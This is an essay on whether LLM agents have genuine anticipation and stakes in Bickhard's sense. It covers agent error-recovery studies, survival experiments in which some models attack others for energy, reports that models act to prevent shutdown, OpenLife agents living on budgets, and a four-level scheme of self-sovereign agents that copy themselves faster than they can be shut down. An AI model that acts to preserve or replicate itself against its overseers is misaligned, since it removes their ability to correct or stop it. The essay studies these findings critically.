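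The formula contains no prediction, though. An agent could choose each action from the record without expecting anything, as a bacterium tumbles when the sugar falls. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) lists "evaluation and monitoring" among the components of an agent, meaning that the agent compares actual with predicted outcomes and replans when needed. An experimenter could test whether a given agent does this by holding the result constant and varying the expectation. Suppose two agents run the same test on the shop owner's website and both get the answer "1 failed". One has just changed the code and expects the test to pass. The other is trying to reproduce the fault and expects it to fail. If the first rechecks its change while the second moves on to the repair, their expectations made a difference. If they do the same thing, they are only reacting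 to the word "failed".

An agent that passed this test would have anticipations that can prove false, and it could detect when they do. Like the frog's, these anticipations would have little content. As with the bacterium in false sugar, an agent that expects a test payment to go through is right if the test server accepts it, even if that server never checks cards as the real one does and customers still can't pay.

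Richer representational content may also be available to an agent that can open a file, search it, change a line, undo the change and open the file again the next day. Each of these possibilities leads to others, and most of them remain possible whatever else the agent does, much as a child can keep returning to the different views of a toy block. A file may be the closest thing such an agent has to an object, provided that the agent anticipates these possibilities and doesn't just respond to whatever text comes next.

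An agent normally keeps what it learns from a tool's result only as long as the record lasts, unless it stores a note. Reinforcement learning adds a lasting effect. If an agent tries to repair the website four times from the same starting point and an automatic check finds that one attempt worked, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training program strengthens the outputs of the successful attempt in proportion to 0.75, the amount by which it beat the average, and weakens the others in proportion to 0.25. The average works like an expectation and the difference like a surprise, but the training program calculates both after the attempts, and the model need not have expected anything. In other designs, a network learns to estimate the score in advance, as the program that learned a board game did. If that network counts as part of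 the learner, then the learner anticipates the outcome.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether any such system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria of success come from the system itself. Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, which they think comes closer to the enactive ideal than language models do. They say language models can't evaluate their outputs without "outsourcing evaluation to external signals".

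This complaint is too broad, because a frog also needs an external signal to find out that it has missed a fly. The kind of signal matters more. A label or a score already evaluates the result, whereas the message "payment declined" only reports an event, and an agent has to work out whether that event is good or bad for its goal. Their second question is harder for the agent, because the user sets the goal and the developer usually chooses the check.

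### What agents do when something goes wrong

Duan and colleagues studied how often agents recover from their own errors. They collected 1,259 records of agents at work and marked 1,403 errors in them. Most of the records came from tasks in browsers and desktop programs, such as editing spreadsheets, and the rest from tasks on websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every mark.

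In one record, the agent had to look up a flight. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure city field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" into the address bar. It recognised the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened the airline's site and resumed the search.

| Model behind the agent | Tasks | Errors | Errors the agent recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Browser and desktop | 588 | 268 (45.6%) |
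| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Browser and desktop | 343 | 226 (65.9%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Browser and desktop | 271 | 165 (60.9%) |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 201 | 66 (32.8%) |

The median recovery took two steps in the browser and desktop tasks and three on websites, although the slowest took 78. On the tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64.4 against 43.8 per cent), so models newer than these probably recover even more often.

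The agents visibly recognised the problem in 553 of the 725 errors from which they recovered, either by acknowledging it or by taking a step aimed at correcting it. Those 553 are 39 per cent of all the errors. Bickhard requires only that a system can sometimes detect its errors, so this would be enough for him if the agents were detecting failed anticipations.

The study can't settle that, because the annotators judged errors against the task the user had set, not against what the agent had predicted. An agent that had expected nothing in particular might still correct itself after a screenshot showed "SEA" in the address bar and an empty departure field. In the remaining 172 recoveries, nobody could identify a point at which the agent recognized its error. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already found out which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between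 their pages. It then chooses the right one, which ends the error without any sign that the agent had noticed it.

After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from later errors in the same record 76.0 per cent of the time if they were of the same type, and 47.5 per cent if they were of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier recovery, which is possible because the earlier episode is still in the record. But the comparison includes only agents that had already recovered once from that type of error, and they may have been good at it from the start. Deleting the earlier episode from the record and checking whether recovery becomes rarer would separate the two explanations.

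Agents can recover from individual errors and still fail the task. They completed 60.0 per cent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0 per cent of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6 per cent of those in which they recovered from none.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports a more direct test of prediction, using the board game Diplomacy, in which players write orders for their armies and fleets and all the pieces move at once. An agent played each game both in the game engine and in a simulation, where a language model predicted how the board would change. The experimenters then replayed the agent's orders from the simulation in the engine. When the model did not have the other players' orders, the agent's plans looked more successful in the simulation than they were in the engine.

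In a further test, the agent considered several possible moves at each turn, the model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the best. This helped mainly when the model also had access to the other players' upcoming moves. These predictions are close to what Bickhard means by indications, because they are about actions the agent could take but mostly doesn't, like the frog's indication of food on the side it leaves alone. Many of the predictions were false, which is a flaw in the model as a planner but doesn't count against the claim that it has something that can be false.

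The evidence on planning in general is less favourable to agents. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) examines claims that agents correct their own errors and recognise when they can't reach a goal. It uses a formal planning language, which lets a program check each step of a plan, and finds little evidence that prompting methods or agent architectures produce competent planning. An agent can reach a goal by luck or fail after a sensible correction, so a test of final outcomes alone can't show whether the agent monitored what it was doing.

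### Whose content is it?

An agent's plans consist of words it learned from human writing. The argument against encodings seems to apply directly to these plans, since a stand-in that borrows its content can't be the basic kind of representation.

*Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, gives the most careful version of this worry. They report asking GPT-3 whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences during the Covid pandemic. It answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. They attribute the answer to patterns in what people with such experiences write, which a model can rearrange somewhat as an artist makes a collage. They think meaning arises largely from how people use language, so a statistical model of that use captures meaning in a partial and distorted way, and readers fill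 in the rest. They therefore don't claim that the model handles form without meaning.

This explanation of GPT-3's answer fits Bickhard's theory well. GPT-3 did not anticipate, as an anxious person does, that a crowded bus would be unpleasant. The explanation applies less easily to the agent that typed into the address bar, because that agent's next steps had to suit what was on the screen, and the website responded to them. Writing about video models, Rafiee and Sutton use an example from Goddu and colleagues, in which a system that has learned the sequence of a traffic light can predict the next colour but has nothing to fall back on when the light breaks. Agents that recover from more than half of their errors in browser and desktop tasks evidently have something to fall back on, though it is unreliable.

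Durt and colleagues could reply that people have written a great deal about typing in the wrong box, so the recovery is one more pattern in that writing. That may be true, but Bickhard can't easily use this reply, because he argued against Millikan that the past as such makes no difference to how a system works now. If so, the human origin of an agent's habits can't by itself keep its present anticipations from having content. The question for him is whether the agent indicates an outcome and can register that a different one has occurred.

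In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue from an enactive position that language models lack embodiment, participation in shared activity, and precariousness. The lack of participation would not be decisive for Bickhard, because his account of anticipation requires interaction but not shared practices, and an agent does interact with files and websites.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have content of their own. They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that only one matters here, the link by which an internal state refers to something in the world. On their view, this link depends on a causal history. For example, people rate a model's answers to questions about cities and tend to mark false ones down, and training on these ratings changes the model's weights. How the model handles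 the word "Paris" therefore depends partly on facts about Paris, by way of the raters. They argue that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for this link.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that Coelho Mollo and Millière say some models achieve this in limited domains without human ratings. Because they decline to say whether language models understand anything, the paper asks what grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding.

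They would reject the premise that a system must have access to its content. They explain content by history, and Bickhard's objection is the same one he made to Dretske and Millikan, who also do so. A file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights exactly would produce the same outputs, but on their view its states would refer to nothing. The objection is no stronger here than it was against Millikan. Training on the outcomes of actions does give their view some support, because an automatic check that runs a program ties the weights to what the program does without a human rater in between.

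Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They begin with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands somebody who asks it for the capital of France, and argue from these that such capacities come in a connected network. They also identify two fallacies in sceptical writing. One is the step from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text", which is no better than concluding that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. The other is treating poor performance as evidence that a capacity is absent, even though children often fail to answer questions and nobody doubts that they have minds.

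Bickhard's case does not depend on the first fallacy, because he names the conditions that he thinks a text predictor fails to meet. The second fallacy is a useful warning about the experiments, because agents that miss half of their errors may still be able to detect errors.

Cappelen and Dever would reject Bickhard's order of explanation. He first asks what could make a state true or false for a system and then looks for systems that qualify, while they start from what the system visibly does. He has a good reason for his order, since behaviour can mislead. Swimming oil droplets, for example, climb a chemical gradient as bacteria do, though the gradient dissolves them. But he also relies on clear cases, such as people and frogs, to decide what the theory has to explain. If talking sensibly about Paris were a clear case, his theory would have to fit it, and the two sides disagree about whether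 it is one.

### Voltages, labels and simulated anticipation

Another line of attack concerns computers as such. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that running a program can't produce conscious experience. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The voltages in a chip vary continuously. A transistor may settle near 5 volts, which is a matter of physics.
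2. To count 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 volts as the same symbol, somebody has to assign them to it. Lerchner calls this alphabetization, and the living, experiencing agent who does it the mapmaker.
3. So a chip performs a computation only relative to a mapmaker.
4. A computation can't produce the experience that somebody must already have for the computation to exist.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, build on this and also draw on Bickhard. They cite an argument by Spencer and colleagues that the physics of a logic gate doesn't determine which function it computes. A gate might output a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0.

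This is a good argument about AND and OR, but it doesn't carry over to anticipation. A circuit could store the voltages for an expected result, compare them with those for the actual result, and start a correction if they differ. If someone swapped the labels 1 and 0 throughout, the two patterns would still differ in the same places and the correction would still start, so whether the circuit registered a mismatch doesn't depend on the labels. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) develops a general version of this idea, in which a physical system implements a computation only if the mapping between them preserves what causes what, including what would have happened with other inputs. It grants that people still have to decide which of these mappings to allow.

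Bishop and Nasuto discuss a similar reply by Kanai, whose slogan is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They accept that a chip's causal organisation is real, but object that the "right" organisation is an abstract type that many systems could share, and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. This objection seems to apply also to their own condition for consciousness, a metabolism that produces and repairs itself, since that is a type that many cells share.

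They also cite *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts less and less often when touched repeatedly. They insist that its learning simply is a set of chemical changes in the cell. In the same sense, an update to a model's weights is a change of charge in memory chips, so the difference between the two has to lie in metabolism rather than in how each is described.

Bishop and Nasuto adopt Bickhard's argument against encodings and his idea that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system. They concede that a sufficiently sophisticated AI system might be genuinely anticipatory, as an economy or a corporate strategy might be, but argue that outsiders build and maintain its predictive model, whereas an organism makes and repairs its own.

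Bickhard's account supports their position but doesn't fit it perfectly. They rely on Aloisius Louie's mathematical result that a system either has full self-producing closure or lacks it, with nothing in between. Bickhard holds that autonomy comes in degrees, and his scale includes a candle flame, which has no such closure.

Lerchner would reject a different premise of interactivism, that representation comes before experience. Bickhard finds representation in creatures as simple as bacteria, whereas Lerchner thinks a concept such as red has to come from experiences of red. Lerchner also points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would do so even if its symbols referred to nothing. But a nerve cell fires for the same reason. If this physical explanation is compatible with content in an animal, it is not obvious why it would rule out content in a machine.

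Lerchner observes that a simulation of photosynthesis produces no glucose, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a simulated calculator really calculates. Whether a simulation of a process is also an instance of it therefore depends on the level of description that defines the process. Anticipation seems to be like calculation. A program that indicates an outcome, meets a different one and changes course because of the difference has actually performed those steps. Self-maintenance is like photosynthesis, since a simulated metabolism doesn't keep the computer running.

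## 2025 and 2026: language-model agents that must keep themselves running

An ordinary agent loses nothing when it fails. If it can't repair the shop owner's website, the loop stops, and the next request starts a new loop with the same weights. Since 2025, a few researchers have built agents that stop running unless they find food in a simulated world or pay for their own computing. These agents might belong above the candle flame on Bickhard's ladder, but to place one there we first have to decide which thing is supposed to be maintaining itself.

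### Four candidates for the self

The smallest candidate is the stored weights, which are a file. The next is one running session, which includes the computation between a request and the final answer and the text that builds up along the way. An agent with memory and a budget consists of many sessions, linked by notes left for later ones. The largest candidate is the deployment, which includes the model, the company that runs it and the users who pay for it. Bickhard does not appear to have ranked any of these, so the verdicts in the table come from applying his definitions and are not his own judgements.

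| Candidate | Does it end if cut off? | Does its activity help to keep it going? | Does it switch activity when conditions change? | Does it detect the change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | No | No, it has no activity | No | No |
| One running session | Yes, unless a program saves it | No, or hardly | Yes, for the sake of its task | Yes, from the results of its actions |
| Agent with memory and a budget | Its activity stops, but its files remain | Somewhat, by saving or earning money | Yes | Partly, since it can read its balance and results |
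| Deployment with company and users | Yes, once the money runs out | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly through its staff |

A file of weights, like a pebble, stays the same when left alone, and it does nothing until a computer loads it.

A running session is different, because a computer's working memory soon loses its contents without power. But the power arrives whatever the session outputs, just as heat reaches Bénard cells whatever pattern they form. An ordinary session also works towards a final answer, which ends it. The agent that typed "SEA" into the address bar switched to another activity, but it would have received just as much power if it had gone on typing there. Such a session has something like the bacterium's switching without the flame's self-maintenance. Bickhard's levels don't include this combination, because he defines recursive self-maintenance as a way of staying self-maintenant.

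The deployment does best on the tests. A company that loses its customers can't pay for staff or electricity, so it changes its prices or its product. Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that the law already treats a corporation as an agent distinct from its members. Philosophers disagree about whether it really is one. French argues that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn individuals' actions into corporate decisions. Velasquez replies that only the members act, and he would presumably say that only the staff notice when sales fall. Christensen and Bickhard, who count cities as autonomous, would probably accept the company. But people who ask whether a language model has anything at stake don't usually mean the company, so the agent with a budget is the more interesting case.

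### Energy that is a number

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for sugar. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 from food. It can also give energy away, kill another agent for its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. At each step, a language model receives a description of the nearby squares, the agent's energy and its notes from the last three steps, and outputs an action. The prompt has no instruction to stay alive, but it includes a statement that an agent without energy will "die" and a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings".

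The energy is only a number, but the program stops calling the model for an agent that has none left, so finding food does help to keep the agent active. This is only because a programmer wrote that rule. If someone deleted it, the agents would run just as well without food.

When food was plentiful, agents built on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their population grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as an intrinsic drive, although the prompt lists reproduction among the available actions. They also found that the variance in agents' energy at reproduction grew roughly as the mean to the power of 1.8, which resembles Taylor's law for animal populations. This is weak evidence that the agents are lifelike, because an exponent near 2 means only that the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the mean, as it does in many nonliving systems.

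Two further experiments put survival in conflict with something else. In one, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In the other, the prompt told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in some runs and in others led through poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill the agent.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Complied, safe path | Complied, poisoned path |
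|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy with its neighbour in 83.3 per cent of trials and never attacked. Five of the eight models never attacked, so the results don't support a general instinct to kill for energy. The samples are also small. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but their averages and standard deviations for sharing fit six per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when the prompt said it was a player in a game. If telling it this made no difference, the six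 attacks would still split at least this unevenly by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Some models may have refused to enter the poison because they treated the task as impossible, rather than to preserve themselves, since an agent that dies on the way can't bring back any treasure. The three models that always complied moved 6.7 squares north on average, about half as far as on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure.

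### Stakes or human text

Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from training. People who write about decisions, scarcity and conflict usually care about survival, and a model that learns to predict their writing picks up the same patterns. Researchers have also reported that, in tests, some models act to prevent their own shutdown or replacement, and the same explanation could apply.

They nevertheless suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine instinct, because it mostly disappeared when the prompt mentioned a game. This evidence is ambiguous. Mentioning a game doesn't change how much energy the agent has, so its effect must come from how the model continues the text. But a man running from a burning building, who certainly has something at stake, will also stop if he learns that he is on a film set.

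A better experiment would separate what the prompt says about survival from what the program does. In one version, the prompt could describe hunger and death as before, while the program keeps agents running even at zero energy. In another, the program could still delete agents at zero, but the prompt would call the number a "counter" and not explain what happens when it drops. If agents fought over energy only in the first version, they would be responding to the prompt's wording. If they learned to protect the counter in the second, their behaviour would depend on what keeps them running. They would need a way to pass on what they learned, because a deleted agent can't use the lesson.

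Even then, unlike a starving bacterium, an agent would not grow weaker as its reserves fell. The model computes as well for an agent with 1 unit of energy as for one with 300, and the shortage reaches it only as a line of text.

Agents also stay active when they don't need to keep themselves running. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran 18 agents, three on each of six models, with a memory but no task or budget. Szeider told the agents that they could do what they wanted and had a program call each one ten times in a row. Seven started projects, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants, four ran experiments on themselves, and seven wrote about their own nature. All three agents built on OpenAI's o3 started projects, and all three built on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about their own nature. Szeider attributes these patterns to training data and the design of the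 models. So when an agent with a budget writes essays or starts a project, we can't infer that the budget is the reason.

### OpenLife: twelve weeks on a budget

In a later experiment, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), money served as the agents' energy. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks from late March 2026, with internet access and no assigned task. Each started with $600, and every call to a language model reduced its balance. An agent whose balance ran out counted as dead. Two agents ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a local model.

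The language model keeps nothing between sessions. A timer starts the agent, and the program gives the model text files describing who the agent is and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files, so each session helps determine the next. Other processes sort its experiences into a network of linked statements, which the agent can use to look up what tends to follow from what. The model also evaluates the results of actions in words. Masumori and colleagues avoided numerical scores because they think no fixed objective suits an open world.

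The files and sessions depend on each other somewhat as a cell's membrane and reactions do, but only in one respect. A file stays as it was if no session rewrites it, unlike a membrane, which breaks down if the cell stops repairing it. The files therefore do not meet Thompson's condition that each process would stop without the others.

#### How the agents changed what they did

The first agent's original timer woke it every five minutes, even at night. Each waking cost a few cents, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. At 3 cents a time, for example, waking every five minutes through an eight-hour night would cost $2.88, while waking once an hour would cost 24 cents. The researchers, not the agent, made the first correction by lengthening the interval. Afterwards the agent took the name sami and put a message to its "next self" in the file that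 describes it. The researchers later let the agents set the interval themselves, which gave the agents a way to save money.

The agents also changed how they sought readers and income. At first they posted a lot, but few people responded, and someone dismissed the posts as "slop". They then wrote fewer, more personal pieces, moved to platforms that suited them better and put more effort into relationships. Another agent, liv, accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others received the warning too.

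These changes are the study's best evidence of recursive self-maintenance. The agents had several activities, the results of one led them to try another, and some of the changes could have helped them last longer. It is less clear whether the changes did help, because the study measures what the agents did much better than what they gained from it.

#### Earning to survive

On day 79, sami compiled 20 of its essays into a short book and put it on sale. A stranger bought a copy for $5 on day 85, and sami discovered the sale about a day later. The $5 was the first money any of the agents had earned outside a task set by the researchers.

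By then the agents no longer had to earn the money that kept them running. None had earned enough, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. At that rate, the sale would have covered eight hours. The agents were less active overall on the allowance, though a large share of their messages were still self-initiated. Masumori and colleagues give two reasons why the agents earned too little. The agents were not yet good at sustained work of their own choosing, and the internet offers them few ways to earn, because many sites require a phone number or a test that the visitor is human. They also observe that language models that are good at solving the problems they are given are much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running.

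The allowance also matters for the theory, because the design was supposed to make the agents' persistence depend on what they did, and the researchers changed it when the agents failed. The change was sensible if they wanted to keep observing the agents, but it means the study never showed an agent keeping itself running.

#### What the study can't settle

The study had no control group, and the researchers changed the system as it ran. They repaired faults, opened accounts for the agents and added tools, often at the agents' request. The most important change came in late April. The researchers deleted instructions, carried over from the software they had started with, that each agent had "no independent goals" and must not pursue self-preservation. They instead told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world, and relabelled the speakers in their records as "self"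 and "other". The share of messages that agents sent without having received one in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues think the new prompts probably caused much of the rise, and acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate what emerged from what they introduced.

The agents could also learn about the project, and several discussed it. If an agent reads that it is an experiment in artificial life, it may well write the way people expect artificial life to write.

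Over roughly the first seven weeks, it became easier to tell from the content of the agents' self-directed writing which agent had produced it, although they still sounded alike in conversation. But a difference between texts doesn't show that the agents maintain themselves, just as differences between two newspapers don't show that either one does.

Masumori and colleagues saw no agent try to escape control or seize resources. They don't claim this guarantees safety, since people controlled the agents' money and could stop any of them.

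### Agents that pay their way and models that copy themselves

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as one that can sustain its own operation without continuing human help. It acts without supervision, obtains the resources it needs, moves or copies itself between computers, and adapts when conditions change. They describe four levels:

1. The agent uses tools, but a person pays for it and can switch it off.
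2. It earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on one host.
3. It copies itself to new computers faster than others can shut the copies down.
4. It also revises its own strategies and code, tests the revisions and reverses those that fail.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least covers the total cost of its model calls, tools, rented computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. OpenLife's agents could hold and spend money but fell far short of this. Sami's $5 over 85 days averages about 6 cents a day. Qu and colleagues do cite a builder who claims that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or more than $28 a day, but they don't say what the agent cost to run.

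They conclude that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but consider one possible in the near term. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which the best agents completed 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. Newer models probably do better, but small mistakes can still accumulate over long projects.

By Bickhard's standards, an agent on the second level would maintain its own operation, and it would do so recursively if it switched between ways of earning money. Qu and colleagues assume, however, that the developer sets the agent's overall goal, such as making money or surviving, and that the agent doesn't revise it. A bacterium doesn't choose its goals either. But if a developer told a self-funding agent to give its money away, it would presumably do so and stop running, and nothing about the way it works would count against the instruction.

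An agent can also persist by copying itself. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asks whether language models can reproduce and evolve. A model that copies its own file can't evolve, because the copies never vary. Hintze therefore tested a method based on a short program that serves as a genome. Running the program builds a new network and trains it to output the same program, occasionally with an error. Given a description of this task, five of nine flagship models wrote a program whose offspring reproduced in turn. None of eighteen smaller models that could run on local hardware did.

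In a population of tiny networks, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent over 16 generations. But when Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to copy themselves, a mutant that hardly trained its offspring took over. The offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out one generation later. Low resource use was a misleading sign of successful copying, much as false sugar is a misleading sign of food for the bacterium.

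A large model can't feasibly reproduce by this kind of training yet. Hintze used a model with 0.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards, to train a new network on the model's output. Sampling and training took about two days on a rented high-end chip. The new network learned to output the genome almost perfectly, but on a set of standard tests it gained only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing.

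Reproduction doesn't by itself make a model self-maintaining. Each copy of a weights file lasts as a pebble does, without needing the other copies. The lineage as a whole might be a better candidate, since Christensen and Bickhard treat species as autonomous systems. Yet some lineages lost the ability to change. In one experiment, the networks' output included the code that copied and mutated their weights, and 12 populations independently came to disable the mutation. From then on they copied themselves perfectly, which would serve them well only as long as their surroundings stayed the same.

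### Individuality, norms and who starts the action

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not agents, using a stricter standard than Bickhard's. Drawing on enactivism, they hold that an agent must produce or at least sustain itself as an individual, that its norms must come from what it needs to continue, and that it must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They call this last condition interactional asymmetry. For example, a nurse may do everything a hospital patient needs, but the patient isn't the one acting.

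Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models fail the first condition, individuality, because people build and maintain them. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text, the network or the hardware, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes. Models fail the second condition, norms, because their standards come from the training procedure and they face no risk of breaking down. Models do better on asymmetry. A model responds to a prompt, but its own output becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes the path it follows. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that memory, planning, tools, checks on earlier output and cooperation with other agents increase this asymmetry but don't supply individuality or norms.

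Later evidence contradicts one of their supporting claims, that models never recognise a mistake unless prompted. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied often recognised their mistakes unprompted after seeing the result of an action. This doesn't affect the main argument, because those agents corrected errors in tasks that users had set.

OpenLife's agents show more asymmetry than a chatbot because they act without anyone writing to them. A timer still wakes them, but they can change its setting, and animals also wake partly because of internal clocks. Barandiaran and Almendros's account of individuality is less restrictive than their verdict suggests, since they allow that an individual can be either a metabolism or a network of habits that sustains itself through activity, as a person's identity does. An agent that keeps rewriting a description of itself could be a rudimentary case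 of such a network. But habits fade without practice, while an agent's files would preserve its description even if the agent never acted on it again.

Bickhard's standard is more lenient because it allows for degrees. He could agree that these agents aren't individuals in the enactive sense and still ask how much they contribute to their own persistence. OpenLife seems to contribute a little, mostly by saving money.

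### What is lost when a program stops

Hinrichs and colleagues point out that a computer can suspend a simulation of their dusty plasma indefinitely, whereas nobody can pause the plasma itself. They call this difference philosophically decisive, because they follow Bickhard in tracing norms to the risk of falling apart. Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system has a stake in what it does only if it ends without its supply of energy or matter.
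2. If an agent's power or money runs out, its weights and notes remain on a disk.
3. Someone can restore the supply a year later, and the agent will carry on from there.
4. So the agent didn't end, and it had no stake.

One possible objection is that living things can pause too, so being able to pause doesn't rule out having something to lose. Laboratories freeze-dry bacteria and revive them years later, and nobody infers that a living bacterium has nothing to lose. Some bacteria can also pause on their own, such as *Bacillus subtilis*, which can form a tough spore when it runs short of food and last for years without any.

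However, the bacterium has to build its spore while it still has the energy, and it dies if it fails, whereas an agent's files survive no matter what the agent does. An agent would be closer to the bacterium if it had to save its own notes before its money ran out and lost everything it hadn't saved. OpenLife's agents write some of their own files, but other processes store their experiences for them, and their records stay on the researchers' computers.

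Step 3 is also not quite true of an agent that operates on the internet. After a year's pause, its passwords might have expired, its website gone offline and its readers left, because all of these need constant upkeep. The agent's position in the world is therefore more fragile than the agent itself, much as a person can lose a job by staying away from it and remain alive. Bickhard thinks a stake in such a position has to grow out of a stake in one's own existence, so he would probably not accept the first as a substitute for the second.

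A defender of the agents can also point out that something that depends on others for money or electricity can still persist. Masumori and colleagues describe their agents as persisting through budgets, platforms, human oversight and recognition by other agents. Hintze makes a similar point about replication, noting that every organism needs things it can't make. Humans must get certain amino acids from food, and a virus needs a host that supplies nearly all its machinery. Bickhard has to agree, since even his candle flame depends on outside supplies.

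This reply is right about dependence, but it makes persistence through money very easy to achieve. A vending machine's takings can pay for its electricity and its next delivery of drinks, so selling drinks helps keep it running. But if sales stop, the machine does nothing in response. An agent that changes what it sells when trade is bad does more than the machine, but being unplugged matters no more to the agent than it does to the machine.

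A further problem is that users who pay for a chatbot may be sustaining the company rather than the model. If the company replaces the model with a better one, users keep paying and the service continues, while the old model's weights sit unused on a disk. Revenue from the old model may even have funded its replacement. The company had a stake in how well the model answered, because the answers helped the company persist. For an agent to have its own stake, its mistakes would have to use up something that it needs and that nobody could restore by adding money to its account.
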